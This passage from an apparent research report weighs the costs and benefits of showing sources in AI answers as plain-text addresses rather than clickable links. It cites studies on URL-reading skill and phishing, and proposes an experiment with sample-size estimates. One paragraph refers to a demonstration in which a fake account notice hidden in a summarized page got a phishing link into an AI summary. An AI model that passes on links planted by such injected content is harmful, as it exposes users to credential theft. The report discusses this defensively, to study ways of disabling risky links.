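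People given the tasks also opened fewer genuine links. Lain and colleagues say the difference of 8.5 percentage points was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it would matter in everyday use, where nearly all links are harmless.

Suppose people try to follow 10,000 links from an AI assistant and 28 are malicious, the share Netcraft found in its 2026 test of login questions. If the tasks had the same effects as in the experiment, they would prevent about 11 visits to malicious pages and about 850 visits to harmless ones, or 77 harmless visits for each malicious one. If each malicious visit cost the user $400, the tasks would be worthwhile only if losing a harmless visit cost less than about $5, before counting the user's time.

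The tasks also added an average of 7 to 10 seconds per link, or 19 to 28 hours over 10,000 links. Lain and colleagues recommend using such tasks only occasionally, in places that need high security. In an AI answer, they would suit a link to a login page better than a link to a newspaper article.

### Can people read a web address?

Writing out an address protects only readers who can tell where it leads. Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters tested this in April 2017 with 1,929 people recruited online (*What is this URL's Destination?*, 2020). Twelve of the test addresses combined an organization's name with an ordinary word, such as profile.facebook.com and facebook.profile.com. The part just before ".com" determines who controls the site, so the first address belongs to Facebook and the second to whoever owns profile.com.

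Each participant saw six addresses of sites owned by the organization named in the address, and six in which the organization's name was only a label in front of somebody else's domain. On average, participants answered correctly for 5.2 of the first six and 1.2 of the second six. Only 8.3% answered all twelve correctly, while 32.2% chose the organization's name every time.

Even the heaviest technology users recognized the misleading addresses only 25.4% of the time, compared with 15.9% for people who relied mainly on laptops and phones and had little coding experience. Albakry and colleagues note that their online participants probably had better technical skills than the general public, so the public may do worse.

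People also overestimate how well they read addresses. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, found that 91 of 94 participants said it was mostly or very true that they knew how to read a web address. They correctly identified 93% of ordinary addresses but only 40% of disguised ones. Among the disguised addresses, they identified 69.8% of those with misspellings. The hardest were very long addresses that began with a familiar name, of which they identified 25.8%.

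Participants who had the help that browsers provide, such as darker text for the domain, identified 61.1% of addresses, compared with 56.1% for those without help. Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021), in *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, found that an explanation in words worked much better than highlighting the domain. In their test with 153 people, participants judged an address's safety correctly 93% of the time with a full report, 83% with a summary and 65% with only the domain highlighted.

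A plain-text address could therefore make a bad source more convincing. Many people take harbortown-library.login-help.example for a link to the library, an impression a bare number would not give. Showing only login-help.example, the part that identifies the owner, would remove the misleading name. A short description of the owner would help more, if it came from the application rather than the linked page.

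A reader who correctly identifies the publisher still has to check whether the page supports the answer. A news article's URL may contain words from its headline, which could show that the source is irrelevant, but the reader can't use it to confirm a figure or a quotation.

### Plain-text sources in AI answers

Neither the MIT experiment nor He and Liu's study shows what happens when readers can see a source but can't open it with a click. The MIT experiment removed the sources, and He and Liu kept them clickable in every layout.

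A plain-text address could raise or lower trust. A familiar domain might reassure readers who would have ignored a numbered citation, and an unfamiliar one might put them off. Readers who notice that they can't click the address may also wonder why, or assume that the application is broken.

The effect on checking is easier to predict. Opening the source takes more work, so readers will probably check less often. For the traveler described earlier, who risked a $40 penalty, following an exact link was worth $1.80 and took $1 worth of her time. If copying and pasting the address took another ten seconds, that would add about 8 cents, and she should still check.

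But most readers probably don't weigh the effort this carefully, and a small obstacle may stop someone who was only mildly curious. Copying an address is also more awkward on a phone. A long address may break across several lines, and a reader who misses the last few characters will get an error page and may blame the source.

Reynolds and colleagues warn in their paper that some PDF viewers turn plain-text addresses into clickable links. A chat application might do the same with any address that a model writes. A developer who wants to disable a link must therefore do so in the application rather than rely on instructions to the model.

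OpenAI requires applications that display its web results to make citations clickable, so showing sources only as plain text would break its rules. Applications built on Gemini can use either clickable links or plain text.

OpenAI's rule makes sense for citations, because they are much more likely to be wrong than dangerous. By the lowest estimate, 11% of claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages, about 40 times the share of malicious links in Netcraft's test. A stolen password does more damage than most unsupported claims, but avoiding a few harmful pages would not justify making every source harder to open.

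Disabling only some links is easier to defend. An application can identify the pages it retrieved as sources, so it could keep those citations clickable and show any other address as plain text. This would have disabled the link in the fake account notice in Permiso's demonstration if the application had detected that the link came from the summarized page. It would not disable a link to a phishing page that the search had returned.

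### An experiment that would settle the question

To measure the effect of plain text, researchers could show everyone the same answers with the same sources and vary only the format.

| Format | What readers see | Opens with a click |
|---|---|---|
| Citation marker | A number | Yes |
| Preview card | Title, site name and domain | Yes |
| Full address | The whole address | Yes |
| Plain-text link | The whole address | No |

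The last two formats differ only in whether readers can click, so comparing them would isolate the effect of being able to click. Comparing the marker with the clickable address would show what readers gain from seeing the address. Each person should see only one format, because someone who has just used clickable links would probably notice when they stopped working.

Within each format, half the citations should be valid and half invalid. The invalid ones should lead to real pages on the right subject that don't support the statement, so readers have to open them to find the problem. A few could lead to obviously unrelated sites, to test whether people notice a bad source from its address alone. Participants should earn more for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so that the researchers could measure reliance as well as trust.

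Counting only clicks would underestimate how often people visit sources written as plain text, because some would copy the address and others would search for the page's title. A browser extension could record every visit to a cited page, however the person got there. It should also record failed attempts to click the plain text, to identify people who wanted to check a source but gave up.

#### How many people it would take

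The number of independent observations needed for each format is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checking rates in the two formats, as a share of answers. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level. If plain text lowered checking from 10% to 7%, the calculation would be

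*n* = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

The table adds two other cases. In the middle row, plain text has the same proportional effect as disabling the original link did in the follow-up by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, where clicks on phishing links fell by about 22%.

| Checking with a clickable address | Checking with plain text | Observations per format |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | about 1,350 |
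| 10% | 7.8% | about 2,600 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

The 10% rate is close to what Ding and colleagues found among paid participants, although they counted hovering as a check. The 1% rate is closer to everyday use of Google's AI Overviews, so an experiment in a realistic setting would need to be several times larger, even to detect a much bigger proportional drop.

These figures are for comparing two formats. Comparing all four with one another takes six comparisons, and a strict correction for that would raise 1,350 to about 2,090.

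The calculation also needs to adjust for repeated answers per person, which Ding and colleagues did not do. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them, the experiment would need 2.8 times as many answers, or about 3,800 per format instead of 1,350, but these could come from 380 people. Recruiting fewer people and showing each more answers would probably be cheaper, although participants may check less as they get tired.

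Measuring whether plain text makes readers worse at telling valid citations from invalid ones would take more data. In the earlier example, with ratings of 6 and 2, a fall in checking from 10% to 7% would lower discrimination from 0.40 to 0.28. If ratings vary as much as they did in the MIT experiment, detecting that change would take about 2,800 independent ratings of valid citations and as many of invalid ones in each format. Researchers would need fewer ratings if they showed each person both kinds of citation, because they could compare ratings from the same person.
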